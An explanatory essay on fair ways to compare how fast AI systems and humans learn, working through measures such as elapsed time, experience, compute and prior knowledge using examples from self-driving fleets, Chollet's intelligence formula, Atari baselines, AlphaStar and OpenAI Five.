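# Fair ways to compare how fast AI systems and humans learn

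## What learning speed means and four ways to measure it

Learning speed measures how little of a resource a person or an AI system needs to reach a stated level of skill. The resource might be calendar time, games of chess, words of text or computation. People usually compare human and AI learning speeds to support a larger argument about how close AI has come to human intelligence or how fast it will improve, and their comparisons often reach opposite conclusions. For example, with enough hardware, a program can become a very strong chess player in an afternoon, but in that time it may play more games than a person could in many lifetimes. Whether it learned faster than a grandmaster depends on whether we count hours or games.

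To compare learning speed, we need to set a skill threshold, the level of performance both learners must reach, and state which resource we are measuring on the way there. Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of learning to the threshold. Experience is the data or interaction a learner receives, counted in games, steps, words or miles driven. Learning speed measured by experience is called sample efficiency. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in learning or acting.

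The fourth basis, prior knowledge, is everything useful a learner brings to the task, whether from design, evolution or earlier learning. Learning uses up the other three but not prior knowledge, which mostly affects where we should start counting them.

### Terms from machine learning

Most of the AI systems in these comparisons are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, the network produces an output, a formula scores it, and software slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. This repeats an enormous number of times. Afterwards, the weights usually stay fixed while the system is in use.

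In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, and its score is a reward that depends on the outcome, such as a won game or a trip without a collision. In self-play, a program learns from games against copies of itself, so only its hardware limits how much experience it can get.

A language model is a network that learns to predict text. It reads text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of writing. A pretrained model can also improve at a task without any change to its weights. If its input includes a couple of examples of an invented notation, it will often use the notation correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it makes the point at which a language model started to learn a given task hard to identify.

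A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a gap of three orders of magnitude is a factor of about a thousand.

### A teenager and a self-driving car

Driving is a popular example because the numbers look so lopsided. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. A cautious upper estimate is 50. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, which it equates with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives while a person watches. Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026) gives Tesla's own count of 10.1 billion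 miles by May 2026, growing by about 28.8 million a day. At that pace the total would be near 16 billion by early December.

These learners have not reached the same threshold, which is one of several things a fair comparison has to hold constant. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Those human drivers are mostly experienced adults, so Waymo's cars are well past the standard of a new licence holder. Tesla's customer cars fall short of that standard in one respect because they still require the driver's full attention, as Carscoops points out. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists six cities in Texas and Florida where the company was expanding unsupervised robotaxi service. But Electrek counts 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles for the Austin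 robotaxis through February 2026, about four times the human rate in similar conditions.

Most of Waymo's driverless miles came after its cars could already drive alone, so the mileage totals also don't show how much experience the system needed to learn. By the time Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver, it had driven tens of millions of miles on public roads over about a decade, plus tens of billions in simulation. Those earlier figures are closer to the experience needed to reach the threshold. Even the right total only roughly measures experience, because a finished system learns nothing from the miles it drives unless engineers feed the recordings back into training.

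The table converts miles to hours at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, taking "tens of millions" as 30 million and "tens of billions" as 20 billion. The last column replaces the teenager's lessons with 16 years of life, or roughly 90,000 hours at about 15 waking hours a day.

| Driving counted for the car | Hours at 30 mph | Ratio to 20–50 hours of lessons | Ratio to 90,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
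| Waymo, public roads, to early 2023 | 1 million | 20,000–50,000 | about 11 |
| Waymo, no human driver, to June 2026 | 9 million | 180,000–450,000 | about 100 |
| Tesla, supervised, to May 2026 | 337 million | 7–17 million | about 3,700 |
| Waymo, simulated, to early 2023 | 670 million | 13–33 million | about 7,400 |

So on experience alone, the car needs from about ten to tens of millions of times as much as the teenager. Dwarkesh argues that even counting the 16 years, the teenager needs at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. That fits Tesla's fleet and Waymo's simulator, but for Waymo's real driving the remaining gap is one or two orders of magnitude. The 90,000 hours are debatable too, since much of childhood has no bearing on driving, and leaving some of it out would widen the gap again.

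Comparing elapsed time gives a different result. At two hours a week, a teenager finishes 50 hours of lessons in about half a year, while Waymo spent about a decade driving on roads before its first million driverless miles. If the teenager's time is counted from birth, the comparison is 16 years to about ten, and the machine is slightly faster. That decade also includes the time engineers spent inventing the methods, which a company retraining its present system would not have to repeat. Elapsed time is an even weaker guide to experience for a fleet, because many cars drive at once. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, which would take one car about 15 years of nonstop driving at 30 miles an hour.

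Comparing compute doesn't give a clean ratio here. Tesla reports its training capacity in megawatts of power, more than 90 for one Texas cluster and more than 115 for another, and the newer one is also used for its humanoid robots. Estimating the FLOP used for driving from those figures would take a lot of guesswork, and so would estimating the FLOP a human brain performs in 16 years.

A count of miles leaves out the prior knowledge that both the teenager and the car bring to driving. Before the first lesson, the teenager can already recognise a cyclist, guess what a pedestrian is about to do and read a road sign. These abilities come partly from evolution and partly from childhood. For the car, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes detailed maps that act as a "prior", a separate safety layer that checks each planned path against physics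 and traffic law, and models trained on both images and language that help interpret scenes such as a police officer's hand signals.

### The size of the network in the car

Part of the remaining gap may come from hardware, according to an essay on the forum LessWrong, because the network that steers a car has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each if nothing else takes up space. The human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one synapse counts as one weight, an equivalence the author calls highly uncertain, the brain is more than a thousand times larger than any network that would fit in that memory. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, disputed the essay's treatment of the driving example.

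Size matters because larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to this in 2022, in a paper known as "Chinchilla":

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. Because the two terms add, a small network's error can't fall below $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, however much data it trains on. The data needed to reach a target error grows without limit as the target approaches that value. If driving follows a law of this shape, a car with a small network needs a very large number of miles to compensate.

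Dwarkesh uses the same formula to argue that size can't explain the human advantage. If a language model splits its compute optimally between weights and data, and the number of weights then goes to infinity, the data needed for the same error falls only by a factor of about ten. At the optimal split, the size term equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. Removing the size term lets the data term grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$, so the data can shrink by a factor of $(1 + \beta/\alpha)^{1/\beta}$. With the paper's values of roughly 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, that factor is about 8.5. Dwarkesh estimates that humans are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than such models, so on these numbers a bigger network would close very little of the gap.

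But that bound assumes starting from the optimal split, and a network small enough to run in a car is probably far from it. If the size term were nine times the data term, an unlimited network could do as well with about 3,700 times less data, since $10^{1/0.28}$ is roughly 3,700. That is as large as the Tesla gap in the last column of the table. The constants come from text and may be quite wrong for driving, so this only shows that the factor of ten doesn't carry over to a network in a car.

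Waymo uses "teacher-student" training, in which a large model learns first and a smaller one, which fits on the car, learns to imitate it. Tesla does something similar to move the driving behaviour of its newer computers onto older ones. But a teacher can run in a data centre, where the car's memory doesn't limit it. If the teachers also need millions of miles, the car's memory doesn't explain why learning to drive takes so many.

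### Does a gap survive the correction?

Byrnes agrees that a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons can't be compared directly with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has life experience. So he proposes giving the machine life experience too. In his thought experiment, any known general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours of practice in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive at a human level. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

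This is a better argument than the raw ratio because it holds experience roughly equal on both sides. But it relies on nobody having done this, which could have more ordinary explanations. Byrnes considers two: that the network would be too big for a car, and that training it would cost too much. He rejects both but doesn't give his reasons in that exchange.

In reply to Byrnes, the essay's author defends the first of these. The author imagines a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a reinforcement learning program that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. This version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. The author gives it a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving experience. The author also concedes that some methods are missing, especially for training a world model (a network's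 internal simulation of what will happen next) whose lessons transfer to new situations, and thinks these methods will probably need more compute.

The two views are closer than they sound. Two years of driving is thousands of hours, much less than Waymo's fleet has logged but far more than 30 hours. It is also experience of driving itself, whereas Byrnes's test allows only general experience before the lessons. Both sides accept that no known method passes the test as Byrnes sets it. They disagree about how much of the shortfall is due to size and how much to an undiscovered algorithm, and the 60% figure is a guess about a system nobody has built. On the evidence so far, a gap remains, though it is probably much smaller than the millions in the middle of the table.

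### Why the basis matters for forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress tend to pick one measure and extrapolate from it. Elon Musk, for example, used miles driven to forecast Tesla's progress on self-driving. According to Electrek, he first indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough and later raised the figure to 10 billion, and the fleet has now passed both while customers still have to watch the road.

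The stakes are higher in forecasts about recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more, and about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could eventually train on something like a single consumer gaming chip. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and less on sample efficiency. The essay's author expects most ways of closing the gap to use extra compute on each example, and estimates that training would take at least 1,000 times the compute budget of the best consumer chip. Yarrow Bouchard, whom the essay also discusses, takes the same gap as a sign that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to close it.

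For many commercial uses the gap may hardly matter. Dwarkesh points out that a company can spread the cost of one very wasteful training run over billions of sessions, which no human student can do. Forecasters who count elapsed time will therefore expect machines to learn new skills quickly wherever they can practise in parallel or in simulation, while those who count experience will expect them to struggle wherever each trial is slow or expensive. AI research involves both kinds of work. A short coding task can be run thousands of times, but a full-scale training run can take months, so nobody can collect millions of them.

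## Choosing the task, the skill level and the learners

One problem with the driving comparison is that the teenager and the cars haven't reached the same standard. Anyone comparing learning speeds first has to choose the task, the skill level to be reached and the learners. Any of these choices can reverse the result.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, was an influential attempt to set rules for fair comparisons between AI systems and humans. Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at games such as chess, because developers can reach any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill.

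### Chollet's formula and conditions

For a set of tasks with a fixed skill threshold on each, Chollet defines a learner's intelligence as

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task. The average runs over the scope, which is the set of tasks on which we want to compare learners.
- $\theta_T$ is the skill threshold for the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on reaching it. Chollet treats this value as subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give no weight to tasks that are irrelevant to people.
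- $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the learner goes through in training. The sum includes only curricula that get the learner to the threshold, each weighted by its probability $P_C$, so a learner that often fails scores lower.
- $P$ is prior knowledge, measured as the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already contains.
- $E$ is experience. It adds up the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of training, then divides by the size of the solution.
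- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing after we take into account the learner's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

Calculating the last three terms requires a way to measure knowledge. Chollet takes it from algorithmic information theory, where the information in something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and a learner's starting state already supplies 400 of them. Its prior knowledge is 0.4. If training provides the other 600 bits and the learner absorbs them all at once, its experience is 0.6 and the denominator is 1. A slower learner with the same start that has to see each fact twice has an experience of 1.2 and a denominator of 1.6, so it scores about 63% as much on that task.

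Generalisation difficulty keeps memorisation from counting as intelligence. If the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the score however well the learner does. The task also adds nothing if developers build the solution into the learner before training starts.

Experience in this sense depends on how much the system or person learns from each game or mile, not on how many there are. Once a car's software has learned a stretch of road, another thousand trips along it add almost no experience. This makes the formula fairer than a raw count but much harder to apply, because mileage logs don't record how much the software learned from each trip.

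Chollet concludes from this that a fair comparison must meet three conditions. The learners must share a scope, meaning they can learn the same tasks. They must aim for the same skill threshold, one they can all reach. They must also start with similar prior knowledge. The more intelligent learner is then the one that needs less experience on average to reach the threshold, though Chollet says we could also compare compute, energy or risk.

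In principle the condition on prior knowledge is unnecessary, because the formula puts prior knowledge and experience on one scale and adds them. But Chollet thought it impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full. We would need the shortest program that solves the task, which no general procedure can find, and a complete description of what the learner starts with, which nobody has for people. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which holds that humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. He says psychologists haven't yet established the exact list with much certainty. So he recommends that a test state what knowledge it assumes, and that we compare only learners whose knowledge is similar enough.

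Applied strictly, that condition would rule out most of the comparisons people want to make, including any between a language model and a child. It is more useful as a reminder to report how unequal the learners' starting points were.

### How the task can favour one side

Language models do very well against people at the task the models are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed each next token in passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 56% on the same dataset, and even a model with 125 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours.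 Their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%.

A model is trained to give a probability to every possible token, not just to pick the most likely one. A second experiment therefore estimated people's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor is choosing between. Nobody can state 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers showed 54 people pairs of candidate tokens, asked how likely each was to be the right one, and calculated the perplexity from the answers. People again did worse than a small model, GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The researchers think part of this gap exists because people are bad at stating probabilities.

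Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible continuation and may need very broad knowledge to do it. Tokens are also an unfamiliar unit for people. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because the filter removed the odd tokens or because it also removed many rare names, which give models an advantage.

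Shlegeris and colleagues consider it unfair to judge models on question-answering or coding, since models don't train specifically for those tasks. But humans have the same disadvantage at next-token prediction, because a model practises it throughout pretraining and the human players had a few hours at most. The task fairly compares how well models and humans predict text, but not how fast they learn language.

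A game that is new to both people and AI systems can still favour one of them. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) presents a game in which players move coloured shapes from a six-by-six board into buckets at its corners. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece, and players learn only whether each move was allowed. The paper tests four rules on which random play succeeds a quarter of the time: sort by shape, use the nearest corner, alternate between two opposite corners, or go round the corners clockwise. About 25 people tried each rule, and two reinforcement learning algorithms made 50 runs at each, starting from random weights.

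People found the four rules about equally hard. Both algorithms found the nearest-corner rule easiest and the shape rule by far the hardest. The researchers think this came from how they had encoded the board, which gave the network no indication that a star in one square resembles a star in another. Testing only the shape rule would therefore make people look better relative to the algorithms than testing only the nearest-corner rule.

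The researchers also loosened the rules, for example by letting every second piece in the clockwise rule go anywhere. The algorithms found every loosened rule easier, since more strategies now worked. People found the loosened sequence rules harder, perhaps because they had fewer rejected moves to learn from. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed looking for such reversals in *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (Bier, Kantor and colleagues, 2019). They noted that if one task is harder than another for machines but easier for people, the reversal holds whatever units we count in. That helps here, because the people played three to seven rounds and the algorithms played thousands. But a reversal shows only which tasks suit which learner, not who learns faster.

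A learner can also fail a test of something it knows. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates what a system knows (competence) from what it does when tested (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. They still drop their toys, but that may only reflect poor control of their hands.

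Firestone collects three ways of keeping such obstacles out of a comparison, mostly from research on image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made networks view pictures through a model of the retina, the changes needed to fool them made the cat look doglike to people as well.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to pick from the network's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
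- Give each side its own version of the task. People's accuracy collapses suddenly when a fragment of a picture gets too small, while networks seemed to decline gradually. But the experimenters had picked the fragments using human results, and networks tested on fragments picked for networks showed the same sudden drop.

Some differences remain after this treatment. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone accepts that as a real difference in ability.

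*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models, and the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen found a clear example. Earlier researchers had given human subjects instructions and practice but given models neither, and had concluded that models handle sentences with deeply nested clauses less reliably than people do. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt to make up for this, they did better than the people had. Instructions and practice are also experience, so giving them to only one side distorts comparisons of learning speed as well as skill.

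### The human score on Atari games

"Human level" is a common skill threshold, but it means little unless researchers specify which human they mean. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers examine the machine's side of a comparison much more critically than the human side. The paper warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The usual human score for Atari video games instead understates what people can do.

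In 2015 DeepMind reported that its deep Q-network, or DQN, had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. To combine games with very different points systems, the researchers used a normalised score, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives as

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

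Random play scores 0%, and 100% is the score of a single professional games tester who'd had brief practice at each game. Many later researchers used the same baseline, and some called their programs superhuman for beating it.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the tester's score a beginner's baseline. They found human world records for 58 games and put them on the same scale, with random play at 0% and the tester at 100%. The median record scored about 4,400%. In a hypothetical game where random play gets 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the record holder 44,100, an agent with 2,100 points has a normalised score of 200%. If the record becomes the 100% mark, the same agent scores about 4.5%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a very similar drop. Its median fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record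 in only two games.

The time limit on each game also affects the score. Researchers commonly stopped play after 30 minutes, and some after five, while people took several hours to set their records. In easy games a good agent never loses, so its score grows with the time allowed. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, it beat no human records with a five-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit.

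Later agents beat the tester on all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still rates agents of that generation far below superhuman level. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) proposes counting the games in which an agent matches or beats the human record.

Records are the better baseline for claims that a program is superhuman. The choice is less obvious for learning speed, because we also need to know how much practice the human needed to reach the threshold. The tester's practice was short and controlled, whereas nobody recorded how many hours the record holders played. For this purpose, a beginner's score after a known amount of practice is more useful than a champion's after an unknown amount, as long as we call it a beginner's score. But one tester is too few to show how much people vary. *A framework for rigorous evaluation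 of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case for measuring people carefully in these comparisons. Anyone who builds a human baseline faces the same choices, including the designers of ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that uses unfamiliar games.

### Comparing whole learning curves

Most of these studies compare finished skill, but a few follow people and machines while they learn, which is closer to what we want to know. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) taught people and machines to sort pictures of invented objects into three categories. The objects were generated by a program that imitates biological growth and evolution, so members of a category share a family resemblance instead of fitting a strict rule.

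The training set had 36 pictures. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds, chose a category and learned whether they were right. After each pass through the set, they classified 51 new pictures without feedback. This cycle ran six times. Six kinds of neural network, each run 20 times, trained on the same pictures with the same kind of feedback. To make up for what adults already know about objects, the networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

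| Learner | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, after six rounds | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks, best round | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks, best round | 96% | 83% |

On new pictures the networks did as well as people or better, and people and networks were all clearly above chance by the second round. Huber and colleagues conclude that networks can match human data efficiency if the conditions are equal. But people did about as well on new pictures as on familiar ones throughout, with an average gap of 0.2 percentage points, while the networks' gap ranged from about 5 to 25 points. Huber and colleagues call this a generalisation lag, and think networks first learn features specific to the training pictures and only later generalise from them.

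The lag is the difference between two accuracies, so a network that memorises its training set quickly will have a large lag even if it does well on new pictures. The lag therefore doesn't mean that the networks needed more pictures. The column for new pictures matters more for learning speed, and the newer networks did better in that column.

The study is also small. The researchers tested 12 people but dropped one for starting above chance and four for showing no clear learning. That leaves seven, and probably makes people look better than they were. Picking each network's best round makes the networks look better too, because some of them got worse towards the end. The result also depends on treating ImageNet as prior knowledge. If we counted those photographs as experience, the networks would have seen far more than 36 pictures.

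The learning curves of people and models crossed in a larger experiment. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, had 70 people learn to tell apart 64 pairs of unfamiliar objects, with 100 trials per pair and a new image each time. People averaged 65% after a single example and 87% by the last trial. They were compared with 2,408 models that fed images through a fixed, pretrained network and learned only a simple final layer. People beat every model over the first five trials, but many models had caught up with or passed them by the last few trials. People therefore learned faster if the skill threshold is low, while some models learned faster if it is high enough, even though the task and the number of examples were the same.

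### Who counts as the learner

Those figures for people are averages, and individuals varied a lot. Of the 22 people who completed all 64 of Lee and DiCarlo's tasks, five were more accurate overall than the best model, averaging 92% against its 88%. The best model still beat the average person, so we have to say whether we are comparing models with the average person or with the best people.

It can be hard to separate an AI learner from the people who built it. Chollet distinguishes the process of learning from its product. A trained chess program is a product, and much of the intelligence behind it belongs to the researchers who designed and trained it. When a person plays chess well, we can assume that person did the learning, but we can't assume this of a program.

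One copy of an AI system is the natural counterpart of one person. A group of copies is more like a profession, whose members practise in parallel and share what they find out, but copies share far more completely. If a thousand copies of a program each practise for an hour and pool their recordings, training uses a thousand hours of experience gathered in one hour, and afterwards every copy can run the same improved weights. A thousand trainee surgeons who each practise for an hour have to pass on what they learned by talking, teaching and writing, which is slow and loses a lot of detail, so none of them ends up equivalent to a surgeon with a thousand hours of practice.

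A laboratory includes the engineers as well as the copies, and much of its learning is missing from a program's training total. Pulick and colleagues tried many ways of presenting the board and past moves to their algorithms before settling on one that worked reasonably well across the rules. Each reported run started from random weights, but its count leaves out the games played during that search. Atari researchers often gave agents only the joystick actions that do something in a particular game, or ended a training round at the first lost life, which helps an agent learn to avoid dying. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed both kinds of help and made the controls slightly unreliable, Rainbow's median fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the human record.

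The closest human counterpart of a laboratory is a culture, in which people develop methods over generations and teach them to beginners. Comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's decade on the road matches one person against a laboratory. It would be better to compare that decade with the much longer period in which people invented cars, traffic rules and driving lessons.

With language models, the learner could be the pretraining run or a single copy in use. A laboratory carries out pretraining, and every copy shares the resulting weights, while in-context learning happens within a single copy. A copy learning an unfamiliar game in context is in much the same position as a person trying the game for the first time, except that the copy starts with everything it learned in the laboratory's training.

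## Counting time and experience

Hours and games can give opposite answers about the same learner, but simple arithmetic connects them. If we measure experience as time spent on the task, then

$$\text{elapsed time} = \frac{\text{experience}}{\text{number of parallel copies} \times \text{speed of each copy}}$$

The speed of a copy is the number of hours of play, driving or other practice it gets through per hour of clock time. If a program needs 1,000 hours of play to reach the skill threshold, ten copies running at twice real speed will reach it in 50 hours. A person can't run as several copies or play faster than real time, and someone who plays eight hours a day has an average speed of a third over the whole day. So a person's hours of experience are always fewer than the hours elapsed, while a program's can be many thousands of times greater.

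### AlphaStar's 13,300 years

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II. This is a strategy game in which two players build bases and armies in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. The LessWrong essay that discussed the small networks in cars puts AlphaStar's self-play at about 13,300 years. That figure is the essay's own calculation:

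$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind ran 12 training setups for 44 days. Each setup trained on about 50,000 steps a second, where a step is one observation and the action that follows it. On average, 0.369 seconds of game time passed between observations.

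The 25,000 is the only inferred figure. The training data was "buffered in memory and replayed twice", and the essay takes this to mean that the program used each step twice, so half of the 50,000 were new. If it means one use plus two repeats, the total falls to about 8,900 years. If the 50,000 already counts only new steps, the total doubles to about 26,700 years. The essay's reading seems the most natural, but the total is accurate only to within a factor of two.

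AlphaStar's experience came entirely from running many matches in parallel, each slower than real time. Each setup ran 16,000 matches at once, for a total of 192,000. Together they produced about 110,000 seconds of play per second, so each match ran at roughly 0.6 times real speed, or less if some matches supplied steps from both players. DeepMind ran about four matches on each processor core.

The 13,300 years of experience were split among 12 agents, each trained in its own setup for about 1,100 years. There was a main agent for each of the game's three races, plus nine "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. We don't count opponents' hours as part of a person's practice, so 1,100 years is the better figure for one AlphaStar player, while 13,300 better describes the whole system that produced it.

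AlphaStar also started by imitating people. Its developers trained it on 971,000 recorded human games. At about ten minutes each, these come to 18.5 years of play, or 37 if we count both players' sides. After this stage, which included some extra training on games won by very strong players, it was better than 84% of ranked players. It was better than 99.5% after 27 days of self-play and 99.8% after 44 days.

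| Skill threshold | Human games imitated | Self-play by the whole system | Days of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 84% of players | 18.5 years | none | 0 |
| Top 0.5% | 18.5 years | about 8,200 years | 27 |
| Better than 99.8% | 18.5 years | about 13,300 years | 44 |

The amount of experience AlphaStar needed depends greatly on the threshold. The middle row may be slightly unfair to AlphaStar, because DeepMind stopped that round of testing while its rating was still rising, after opponents had worked out that they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues describe the human games as critical to the final result, so we can't treat the imitation stage as a small head start that more self-play would have replaced.

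According to the essay, a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play. Being competitive is a lower standard than Grandmaster, but even with a generous allowance for that difference, AlphaStar needed hundreds or thousands of times more experience than a person. It took less elapsed time, since 44 days is shorter than almost any human career.

Figures like these are easy to attach to the wrong run. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an earlier version whose agents each experienced up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training. PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers at StarCraft* gives the same 200 years for the later 44-day run, but the calculation above suggests about 1,100 years.

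### OpenAI Five and the missing months

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-against-five game Dota 2, needed even more play. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, in a version limited to 17 of the game's 117 playable characters. It didn't start from human games. OpenAI (2019) reports about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, "an average of 250 years of simulated experience per day".

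Spread over ten months, 45,000 years would average about 150 years a day, not 250. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference. The program trained for only 180 days, and the rest of the ten months was spent on restarts and on going back to earlier versions when something had gone wrong. At 250 years a day, 180 days gives exactly 45,000 years.

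OpenAI ran the games at about half real speed, because its machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many games at once and produced more play overall. Putting that speed into the identity gives about 180,000 simultaneous games, which fits OpenAI's remark about running "hundreds of thousands of instances". Some news reports assumed that the games ran fast. *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, for example, describes play "at an accelerated rate".

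The comparison also depends on whose time we count. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that, at an earlier stage, a single day of training amounted to 180 years of games, or 900 years if we add up the time of all five players on the team. A comparison with one human player should use the smaller figure, because a human's hours don't include those of their teammates. But there is also a case for the larger figure, because the same network controlled all five characters and learned from what happened to each of them.

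Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, has said that a person takes 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a Dota professional, which is about four to seven years at eight hours a day. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play are about 394 million hours. It therefore needed roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as much experience as a person, although it learned five to eight times faster in elapsed time.

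The second ratio uses a training time of ten months, which is only one of several defensible figures. During those months, OpenAI kept changing the program, and Valve, which makes Dota 2, kept changing the game. To avoid starting again each time, OpenAI transferred the trained weights to the altered network, a procedure it called surgery. It did this more than twenty times, and many other attempts failed. After the project ended, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. This run, called Rerun, took two months, and the resulting network won over 98% of its games against the original.

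The finished method learns Dota in two months, but OpenAI took at least ten months to produce a champion, plus the work that came before the run started. Berner and colleagues state explicitly that Rerun depended on a codebase and lessons that existed only because of the longer run. AlphaStar's 44 days similarly leave out earlier work by DeepMind, which had been building research tools for StarCraft with the game's publisher since 2016.

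Published training times are usually closer to Rerun, since researchers tend to report the run that worked. These times are reasonable for anyone who plans to repeat the run, but misleading in a forecast about new tasks, where nobody has yet searched for a run that works.

### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, thinks that parallel copies give AI systems a basic advantage over people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) points out that identical copies of a network can each study different data and then average their weight changes. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so they have to rely on teaching, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In an interview excerpt published by CEOInterviews as *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton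 estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share updates.

The mathematics is simple if the copies share often. Suppose $n$ copies all have the same weights $w$. Copy $i$ calculates from its own data a direction $g_i$ in which to change them, and takes a step of size $\eta$. Averaging the results gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w - \eta\, g_i\right) = w - \eta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\right)$$

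The right-hand side is what one network would get by taking a single step on all the copies' data. Pooling therefore loses nothing, as long as the copies average after every step. OpenAI Five did this with up to 1,536 graphics processors. Each calculated a change from its own sample of play, and the system averaged the changes before applying them.

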